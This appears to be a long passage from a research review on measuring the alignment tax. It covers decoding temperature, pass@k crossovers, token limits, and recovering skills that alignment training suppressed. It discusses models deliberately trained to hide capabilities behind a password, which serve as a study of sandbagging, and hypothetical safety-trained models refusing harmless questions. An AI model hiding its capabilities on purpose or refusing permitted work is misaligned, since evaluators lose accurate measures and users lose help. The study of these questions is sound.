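When the base model borrows tokens, the trained model makes the crucial choices, so the 18.4% doesn't measure the base model's own performance. The 13.2% can count towards the base model's ceiling if the permitted methods include a fixed opening word. On AIME, then, decoding methods that used the base model alone closed less than half of the gap that training had created. The experiment shows that a few decisions can cause a large difference in scores, but not whether a better prompt could have led the base model to make those decisions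 itself.

### Preference and safety training

The experiments by Karan and Du and by Zhang and colleagues mostly concern reinforcement learning for reasoning, and only some of their findings should carry over to alignment training. The concentration of probability does, since Kadavath and colleagues and later researchers observed it directly in models trained on human feedback. A comparison at temperature 1 will therefore often put the base model at a disadvantage, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that this disadvantage can account for most of an apparent bonus in mathematics.

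Selecting likely text works in mathematics because a base model's likelier solutions are more often correct. It is less likely to work for tone, caution and refusal, which preference training also rewards, because a likelier answer isn't necessarily better in those respects. Karan and Du's results on the helpfulness test AlpacaEval 2.0 are mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling raised the win rate from 7.1% to 8.6%, but low temperature reduced it to 5.3%.

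Temperature also affects how often a safety-trained model refuses. Suppose an aligned model can answer a harmless question correctly, but at temperature 1 it starts with a refusal 60% of the time and with the answer 40% of the time, so it scores 40%. At temperature 0.25 the refusal becomes more likely and the score falls to 16%, and with greedy decoding it falls to zero. A base model that never refuses would probably improve over the same range, so lowering the temperature for both models would increase the measured tax by raising the base model's score and lowering the aligned model's. If the aligned model instead started with a refusal only 40% of the time at temperature 1, greedy decoding would remove the refusals and the tester would not see the problem.

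Selecting the most likely complete answer could make this worse. A standard refusal is short and predictable, so it may have a higher total probability than any single correct solution. None of the power-sampling studies tested this on a safety-trained model. Readers can't tell how much of Huang and colleagues' 30.9-point safety tax depends on temperature without knowing which temperature they used.

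The finding that 4% of tokens account for most of the gain may not hold for preference training either. When Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its aligned version, the two models' most likely tokens differed at 22% of positions. The 22% isn't strictly comparable with the 4%, because it was measured on the aligned model's own text, but preference training seems to change more of the wording.

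Ji and colleagues warn that their sampler could bring out hazardous knowledge in a base model as effectively as it brings out mathematics. A risk evaluator who sampled from a base model only at temperature 1 could therefore underestimate what someone with access to its parameters could get from it. Comparing it with an aligned model at the same temperature would not correct the error. Evaluators should search for the best decoding settings for each model separately, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

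## Does the answer change with the number of attempts and the token limit?

Yes, changing either one can move the trained model from ahead of the base model to behind it. Training that makes a model more reliable often makes its answers less varied, so the trained model tends to lead when each model gets one attempt but may fall behind when each gets hundreds. A token limit can create or hide such a reversal by cutting off one model's answers more often than the other's. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from RLVR, which trains for reasoning, and very little comes from preference or safety training.

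### How more attempts can reverse the result

To estimate pass@k for one problem, a tester samples n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. The usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If a model gets one answer in four right, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − 0.25)² gives 43.75%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

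Suppose a starting model solves every problem with probability 0.05. After training, it solves 40% of the problems with probability 0.30 and never solves the rest. These are the scores, in percent:

| Attempts | Starting model | Trained model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| 3 | 14 | 26 | −12 |
| 10 | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| 20 | 64 | 40 | 24 |
| 64 | 96 | 40 | 56 |

The curves for the base and aligned models cross at ten attempts. The training improved the results for someone who asks once, but made them much worse for someone who can try 64 times and recognise a correct answer.

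With many attempts, the score depends mostly on problems that a model rarely solves. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%, even though the one-attempt score for that problem drops by less than one percentage point.

### Crossovers after reasoning training

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23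 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

They also followed one training run on Qwen2.5-7B. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems, and the scores are for 821 that the model did not train on:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
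| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the trained model leads the base model by 18.1 points with one attempt but trails it by 5.2 points with 256. On MATH500, scores with 256 attempts are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. The base model doesn't always catch up, even with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at that number of attempts, as were three of the six on Omni-MATH.

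Both models got the same zero-shot prompt. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples because they might have affected the base model's reasoning, and the base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical answers as a result. That probably explains much of the 40-point gap on MATH500 at one attempt. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the base model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model under better settings. A bad prompt matters less with 256 attempts, since some answers will be in the right format anyway. Extra attempts are therefore a form of elicitation that helps the base model more.

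Less varied answers explain part of the trained models' deficit, but apparently not all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it did slightly better but still fell behind. Zhang and colleagues, who used a trained model to choose a few of its base model's tokens, are also cautious about the cause. In one set of AIME results, the trained model solved 66.8% of the problems within 256 attempts, the base model solved 68.3%, and the base model with some tokens chosen by the trained model solved 72.5%. The first two figures differ by at most two problems. The third suggests that the trained model's token choices needn't reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

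### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model will probably reach the right answer at least once through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky guesses account for many of the base models' successes that come only after many attempts.

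CoT-Pass@K uses the same formula as Pass@K but counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning is correct too. One study used both measures to compare the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, at up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each piece of reasoning several times. When only the final answer counted, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts.

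Other tests fit this explanation less well. On MATH-500 and AMC23, training made little difference because the base model could already solve most problems properly within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model did not improve. Wen and colleagues suggest that training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers had not prepared it for physics and free-form answers.

Guessing also can't explain the crossovers in programming, where a program has to pass every test and a guess almost never will. Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the mathematics by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, and the evidence from Wen and colleagues depends on an automatic judge and mainly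 on one pair of models. Guessing probably explains much of the base model's gain at large k on AIME, but not the crossovers in general. A tester can mostly avoid the dispute by using large k only where a wrong method is unlikely to give a right answer.

### Testing whether the curves really cross

Until recently, researchers mostly identified crossovers by looking at a graph. Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* that this is not enough. The estimates at 100 and 101 attempts use the same sampled answers, so they tend to be wrong together. Separate error bars at each point can't show whether the whole curve changes sign.

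The paper's test works on the difference between the two models:

1. For each problem, subtract the starting model's pass@k from the trained model's, at every k.
2. Average over the problems to get a curve, D(k), which is the tax with its sign reversed.
3. Multiply each problem's deviation from that average by a random number, using the same number at every k, and average again. Repeating this 4,000 times shows how far the whole curve could move by chance.
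4. Draw a band, D(k) ± c·s(k), where s(k) is the standard error and c is large enough for the band to contain the entire true curve 95% of the time.

A crossover counts only if the band lies wholly above zero at some number of attempts and wholly below zero at a larger one.

Yang applied the test to nine publicly available RLVR models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Only one model passed, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, and its band fell below zero by less than 0.1 points. None passed after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, between 25 and 74 attempts, but three of these models failed the test.

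Those crossovers are therefore uncertain, but they may still be real. For another of the nine models, ProRL, Yang estimates that the test had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the size the data suggested. Adding problems improves the chance of detection much more than adding attempts. With about a million answers in total, 128 answers per model to each of 4,000 problems would give an 88% chance of detecting the late loss of another model, DeepScaleR. The same total spread over 1,000 problems, with 512 answers per model to each, would give only a 49% chance.

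### Answers cut off by the token limit

Yang's clearest example of the token limit's influence is DeepScaleR, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its starting model is not a base model, because it had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Yang ran both on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at 1 attempt | Crossover |
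|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible at 27 attempts, not confirmed |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Confirmed, between 9 and 33 attempts |

Raising the token limit above 8,000 cut the bonus at one attempt by more than half and revealed a tax at larger numbers of attempts. The 8,000-token limit had understated the starting model's ability, because the model fails any problem that needs a longer answer than the limit allows, however many attempts it gets.

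A tight token limit can also hurt the trained model more than the starting model, enough to make training that looked helpful look harmful. In a programming test with 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both led their shared starting model at one attempt, and neither had a confirmed loss with more attempts. With 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50% of the starting model's answers and between 61% and 82% of the trained models' answers, and both trained models scored below the starting model at every number of attempts up to 64.

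The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most extreme case, reaching the 8,000-token limit on 78% of its answers. One trained version's lead over it grew from 26 points at one attempt to 38 points at 128 attempts. It's hard to know how much of that lead comes from mathematical skill. Worked examples might have taught the base model to stop when it had finished.

To reduce these problems, Yang gathered 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens. Each model answered each problem 128 times:

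| Trained model | Parameters | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Crossovers occur in some models but not all. Size may explain why the larger models show no crossover, but the models also differ in developer and training method, and four models are too few to separate these effects. Where a crossover occurred, the late tax was about 2 points, much smaller than the early bonus.

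### Problems that become locked

Those 2 points come from a small group of problems. DeepScaleR never solved 33 of the 1,060 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and it solved 12 that the starting model had not. The difference is 21 problems, or 2%. ProRL lost 33 problems and gained 11. Across the models whose curves crossed, Yang found that between 2% and 3% of problems were solved by the starting model but never by the trained model.

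ProRL's training had opposite effects on two AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had solved at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang reports that leaving out the locked problems removes every crossover. At 128 attempts this is bound to happen, because leaving them out removes all the losses and keeps all the gains. Better evidence is that the crossovers remained when Yang instead left out the same number of the hardest problems, chosen without looking at the trained model's results.

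Some problems appear locked only by chance. An unchanged model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has about a 37% chance of failing all of another 128. Of the 27 problems that the starting model solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 44% and DeepScaleR never solved 59%, so chance could explain a good part of both figures. But when ProRL made 4,352 attempts at each of 22 locked problems from the 16,000-token experiment, it still failed to solve 13.

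On the locked problems, the models mostly repeated the same wrong answer. With the 32,000-token limit, a single wrong answer made up between 51% and 58% of responses, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that had not become locked. The models finished over 99% of their answers to the locked problems, so cut-off answers do not explain the failures. On one geometry problem, a trained model identified the overlap between two regions, which was the key to the solution, but did not use it and gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

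Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the starting model and had ProRL finish it. On nine locked problems, ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. It reached the right answer only 17% of the time when given the first 4,096 tokens, which in many cases were nearly the whole solution.

### Up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their data, length of training and starting point, so Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used reinforcement learning with different settings, and the fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. Every model answered 3,000 new problems 256 times each, then answered the 700 hardest another 4,096 times each.

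All four reinforcement-learning models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. At 4,096 attempts the deficits were small, between 10 and 17 problems out of 3,000, and none was large enough on its own to rule out chance. Only one of the four models had a confirmed crossover. One of the models had led by 23 points at one attempt, so for most purposes the training was a large improvement with a very small disadvantage at high numbers of attempts.

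The fine-tuned model had a smaller early lead, 12 points, but it never fell behind and was still ahead by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts. In an earlier test, it had averaged about 9 different answers per problem, compared with 18 for the base model and about 4 for the reinforcement-learning models.

Testers can't replace the large experiment with a forecast from a smaller one. Yang's estimates from the first 256 answers predicted the wrong sign at 4,096 attempts for two of the five models. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand will usually solve the problem zero times in 256 answers, as will a model with a rate of one in a hundred thousand, so the smaller experiment usually can't distinguish them.

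The effect of reinforcement learning on many-attempt scores can depend on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter base model and tested it on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised its scores at both 1 and 32 attempts. When they fine-tuned the model on written solutions first, reinforcement learning still raised the one-attempt score but lowered the score at 32.

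Bansal and colleagues gave the base model eight worked examples, the number that worked best for it, and gave the trained models none because they had already learned the format. This is a fairer comparison than using the same zero-shot prompt for both. But their 32 attempts may be too few to show the base model overtaking the trained ones, since in Yang's comparison that didn't happen until about 200 attempts.

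Training can also have the opposite effect. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that makes a model's programs more varied. Among nine models, the six with the least varied programs gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points at 100 attempts, but the method lowered one-attempt scores on all the datasets. Whether a tester would report a tax or a bonus from this training therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

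### Agents that search for information

An agent is also limited by the number of times it can act before it must answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures pass@(k, T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts with at most T rounds of searching in each. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent first has to find out who directed the film. If it has only one round, it can't make the second search, however many attempts it gets.

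Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, to use a search tool. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the starting model scored 36.3% with one attempt and the trained model scored 33.5%. The trained model took the lead at about four attempts, and at 64 it had solved 81 questions to the starting model's 77. In the mathematics results, the order of the models reversed in the opposite direction.

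Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do. That may be true, but the trained model gained only five questions and lost one. If each of those six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The effect was also specific to these questions. On mathematics without the tool, both models solved 84 of 100 problems with 64 attempts per problem.

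The difference between training methods was clearer. A model fine-tuned on example searches for the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the linked questions. The reinforcement-learning model solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others. Fine-tuning reduced variety from about 40 different sequences of searches per question to 15, while reinforcement learning slightly increased it. In Yang's experiment, reinforcement learning had reduced variety the most. In both studies, the method that kept more variety did better with many attempts.

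Reinforcement learning should also keep its lead over more attempts on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. A starting model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task once in 1,024 attempts on average, and has about a 6% chance of completing it within 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time and almost certainly succeeds within 64 attempts. The starting model would need thousands of attempts to catch up.

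### Preference and safety training

Few studies appear to have measured pass@k before and after preference or safety training. The theory gives some reason to expect crossovers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the usual methods make a model overrepresent whatever the majority of raters prefer. Consider two answers that are equally likely before training, of which a share r of raters prefer the first. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the first answer become

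(r / (1 − r))^(1/β),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Values of β are typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the model gives it 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the optimum. But if raters slightly prefer one way of solving problems, the model may almost stop using the others, including on problems where only the others work.

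*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) provides the closest direct evidence. It changes a common preference-training method to keep the model's answers more varied, and the modified method did well on pass@k. This suggests that ordinary preference training can reduce performance somewhat at large k, but it doesn't measure the size of any alignment tax.

Refusals could produce the reverse pattern. If a safety-trained model refuses a harmless question 60% of the time at random and otherwise answers correctly, it scores 40% with one attempt and 92% with five. The tax would then shrink as attempts increased. If the model always refuses the question, more attempts won't help. Testing at several values of k would help distinguish occasional refusals from consistent ones.

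### Which number of attempts to use

For most ordinary requests, an estimate of the alignment tax should use one attempt. Someone who asks for medical information or a summary usually can't tell which of 64 answers is best, and reading them all would take too long. In the invented example, 64 answers from the starting model would include about three correct ones. The 96% score assumes that the user can find one of them.

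Large k suits tasks with a reliable checker, such as programs with good tests or proofs that a computer can verify. It also suits some risk evaluations, because an attacker can often find out whether an exploit works by running it. In these cases, the right k is the number of attempts the user could make, and evaluators should test at that number directly. People who retry a few times after an obvious failure fall between these cases, and three or five attempts would be realistic for them.

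Matching tokens instead of attempts can reverse the result again. If the starting model in the example wrote answers twice as long as the trained model's, it would get five attempts to the trained model's ten, and the 1-point tax would become a 16-point bonus.

For any k, Yang recommends reporting the token limit and the share of each model's answers that it cuts off, and checking whether a higher limit changes the result. These steps matter even for one-attempt scores, as DeepScaleR's lead showed. Where users face a real limit, evaluators measuring a default-use tax should keep it, because users would get the same cut-off answers. To estimate lost skill, evaluators should raise the limit until few answers from either model reach it.

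## Are missing skills lost or only suppressed?

Many missing skills are at least partly suppressed: the model still has them but doesn't show them under ordinary prompting. In several experiments, a different prompt or a little extra training brought back most of what was missing. But few of those experiments concern skills that went missing in preference or safety training, and extra training can reteach a skill as well as reveal it.

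A suppressed skill counts towards the default-use tax but not the ceiling tax. Suppose a base model scores 70 on a test however the tester prompts it, while its aligned version scores 50 on a plain question and 68 after three worked examples. The default-use tax is 20 points, since ordinary users don't supply worked examples, and the ceiling tax is 2. The equal-effort tax is 20 if both models get only the plain question and 2 if both also get the examples. If training had destroyed the skill, all three figures would be close to 20.

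*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition in which a model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

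### Prompts that bring a skill back

In 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning may suppress a skill by biasing how a model infers its task from the prompt. The bias would favour tasks in the fine-tuning data, so a prompt that looks unlike those data should escape it. Their method, conjugate prompting, rewrites a request so that it looks less familiar but still needs the same skill. Most fine-tuning data are in English, so they translated the prompt into another language. This partly recovered the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction training had weakened, and reasoning ability, which training on code had weakened.

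Translation is a good test of whether a skill is lost or only suppressed because it normally makes a task harder. If an aligned model does better in a language it has seen less of, the extra difficulty can't explain the improvement, and the translated question gives the model no new information about the task. But translation probably lowers accuracy somewhat, so it may not reveal all of the skill that remains. Testers who use it to estimate a ceiling tax should give the base model the same translated prompts.

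A plain instruction is sometimes enough to restore a missing skill. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at supporting someone emotionally without giving unwanted advice. On 30 scenarios, adding one instruction to reflect and validate, and to advise only if asked, brought GPT-5 up to GPT-4.1's level. A second judge confirmed the direction of the result. The paper doesn't claim that any particular training caused the decline, which would be hard to establish from outside OpenAI. The result is convincing for this kind of behaviour, because a model that follows instructions can usually stop giving advice when told to, but it is little evidence about skills such as algebra, which an instruction can't teach.

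*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) offers weaker evidence. Three chat models wrote 300 stories and pieces of advice, none of which solved a problem through supernatural help or unexplained coincidence. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80–87% of trials. One person marked all the answers, and there was no base model for comparison. The experiment also concerns a choice of content, and avoiding miracles in a story doesn't mean a model has lost the ability to write about them.

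### Variety after preference training

Preference training often makes a model's answers more alike, and a prompt can undo part of this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ask the model for several responses together with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They tested the method on Tulu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, starting from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The task was to continue a poem. They measured variety as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between the answers:

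| Stage of training | Ordinary request | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | about 30 |
| After preference training | 10.8 | about 30 |

After preference training, the model kept 23.8% of the base model's variety under an ordinary request and 66.8% under the Verbalized Sampling prompt. With that prompt, the variety score stayed at about 30% through preference training, so the variety that this stage removed from ordinary responses looks suppressed rather than lost. The larger drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, and the prompt recovered less than half of it.

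Zhang and colleagues trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to prefer the one that a base model considered more likely. Suppose the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. The theoretical optimum of preference training is then

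π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where π_base is the base model's probability, r_true is the true quality and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. For two equally good jokes, only the first factor matters. If the base model splits its choice 60 to 40, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6 and the trained model splits it 92 to 8. The second joke is still there and still ranks second. This is the same sharpening of whole answers that power sampling aims for, and it makes answers rarer without removing them.

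On this account, Verbalized Sampling works because the most typical reply to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is a varied set, while the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke. Most of the gain may come from asking for several answers. When people rated variety from 1 to 4, jokes scored 1.83 with an ordinary request, 2.93 with a request for a list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 93.8% of the possibilities with a verbalized prompt and 92.4% without, but GPT-4o covered 87.2% with it and 92.8% without.

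A more serious doubt is whether this recovers the base model's variety at all. A model that writes five poems in one reply can make each one different from those before it, which a base model sampling separate answers can't do, so the variety might come from following instructions well. However, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, and over ten trials the average probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a public collection of pretraining text. This suggests the model retained a good approximation of the original distribution, though the test covered only one question. On 40 questions with many right answers, the method also produced a wider range of correct answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

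Some of the narrowing depends on the format of the conversation. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers in a chat template limit the range of an instruction-trained model's answers, even at high temperatures. A tester who samples the base model without a template and the aligned model with one would attribute the template's effect to the training. Not every kind of fine-tuning reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the data, whether it starts too high or too low.

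### Chess and the chat format

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play chess against Stockfish, a chess program, on its easiest setting. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that continues a text instead of replying in a conversation, did far better than the rest. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes it as a serious opponent for Stockfish at low settings.

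*Rauno's shortform* lists Dynomight's four possible explanations for why one OpenAI model plays chess better than others. Large base models might be able to play chess until instruction training destroys the ability. OpenAI might have trained this model on more chess, some network designs might suit chess better, or different kinds of training data might compete. In other model families, the base and chat versions performed much more alike, but this is only weak evidence against the first explanation. A commenter pointed out that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction instead of a game to continue, so their poor results could reflect weak elicitation rather than a lack of skill.

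Dynomight's follow-up a week later supported a different answer, that the chat format was the main problem. According to Willison (2024), the two prompt changes that helped GPT-4o most were including three examples of a partial game with a valid next move, and making the model repeat the whole game before giving its move. With both, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Repeating the game puts a list of moves directly before the answer, which resembles the chess that OpenAI had included in GPT-4's pretraining data. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

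GPT-4o had clearly kept more chess ability than its first results suggested. But it isn't an aligned version of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and its own base model might play better than either of them, so the experiment can't rule out that alignment training reduced GPT-4o's chess ability.

Earlier in 2024, another chess experiment had shown that fine-tuning can fail to recover a skill. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, a post first titled *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, compares two ways of presenting a game to the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. One lists all the moves so far in a single message. The other puts each side's moves in alternating messages, as if the user and the model were playing. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences between prompts that used the single list, but the alternating format still led to more illegal moves, although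 the training data were otherwise the same.

Testing only the alternating format would have underestimated what the model could do. Even with the better format, the fine-tuned chat model made illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made them 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. With its best prompts, though, the chat model did not choose clearly worse moves. Commenters thought that more training examples, or fine-tuning more of the parameters, might have closed the gap. They also asked for the narrower title because the experiment covered only one model and one game.

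### A little training on the old task

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge intact. To study it, they invented people with birthdays, universities, employers and other details, which a model could learn only from their data:

1. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people.
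2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, until it got nearly all of them right.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.
4. At many points along the way, they took a copy, trained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half.

After 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The copies that got the recovery training still scored nearly 100% at that point. By the end of the third stage, accuracy was about 20% without recovery training and 96% with it. About 76 points of the roughly 80-point drop were therefore suppressed knowledge, and 4 were lost.

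The test works because the answers are arbitrary facts. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, so the recovery training could restore the habit of answering but couldn't teach the model the other birthdays. Real skills overlap more, so practising half of a set of algebra problems could easily teach a model how to solve the other half.

In their safety experiment, later fine-tuning had removed the refusals of Llama 2 7B Chat, and ten examples of refusals brought its safety score back from 0% to about 99%. This result needs careful interpretation because the examples restored the alignment itself, whereas an alignment tax is a loss of skills caused by alignment. Refusing is also easy to learn, so the ten examples might have taught it afresh.

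### Skills locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues created models whose skills they knew were suppressed, not lost. They fine-tuned each model to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much skill the model has. They then tried to recover that skill without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics, but the multiple-choice questions in MMLU took a few hundred. Training on solutions from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, left the locked model below its performance with the password, no matter how many solutions were used. On a fourth task, explaining why a piece of code was wrong, even good demonstrations never brought the score up to the level with the password, perhaps because the locked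 model couldn't imitate them well.

Recovery also spread from one kind of problem to another. Training on 512 examples from one area of mathematics usually unlocked the other areas as effectively as training on a mixed set, and some of this transfer persisted when each area had its own password. Examples from an area outside the original locking data helped much less.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no demonstrations. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining errors if the locked model's ordinary answers were already good enough. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never produced a correct solution to reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore miss a skill that a single demonstration would reveal.

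A password is a simple way of suppressing a skill, and alignment training may do something more complicated. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of the models to be especially good at the task before locking them, which probably made the skill easier to bring back. In a small experiment with models locked from the beginning of their training, recovery took two to four times as many examples. These experiments show that a suppressed skill can come back very quickly, but not that a skill missing from an aligned model is suppressed.

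### Telling recovery from relearning

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning ordinary models, in which nobody deliberately planted hidden skills, may reteach a skill instead of revealing it. Train-before-test, which gives every model the same task training, has the same problem. Several checks make relearning less likely.

The simplest way to tell whether a skill was lost or only suppressed is to give the model very few examples. One programming solution can't teach a model to program, so if the score jumps after one, most of the skill must already have been there. No fixed number of examples separates recovery from relearning, because examples differ in how much they can teach. The label on a question with four options carries at most two bits of information, so 300 labels contain at most 75 bytes, far too little to teach the general knowledge that MMLU covers, but a few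 hundred detailed solutions could teach a good deal of mathematics. Testers should report the score after one example, ten, a hundred and so on, because an early jump followed by a plateau suggests recovery, while a slow climb suggests learning.

Another check is to train the model on something other than what the test measures. Zheng and colleagues did this by dividing the invented people's details into halves. They also followed a chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, as it learned eight tasks in turn. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero, then rose again during training on later ones. The later tasks didn't include the earlier task's data, so the rebound is fairly good evidence that the skill had been suppressed. But tasks such as mathematics and programming overlap, so the model could have relearned some of it.

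Training on bad demonstrations can also help show whether a skill is lost or only suppressed. In a side experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's poor answers, and correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than the locked models' own, so the added ability is very unlikely to have come from them.

The most direct check is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the aligned model had needed 20 rounds of fine-tuning examples to go from 50 to 68. A tester could give the same examples to an earlier pretraining version of the base model that also scores 50. If that model rises to 53, new learning accounts for about 3 points of the aligned model's 18-point gain, and the other 15 are probably recovery. If it rises to 66, new learning could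 account for nearly all of the gain. Zheng and colleagues ran a version of this check by applying their recovery training to copies from the pretraining stage, some of which had not yet learned all the facts.

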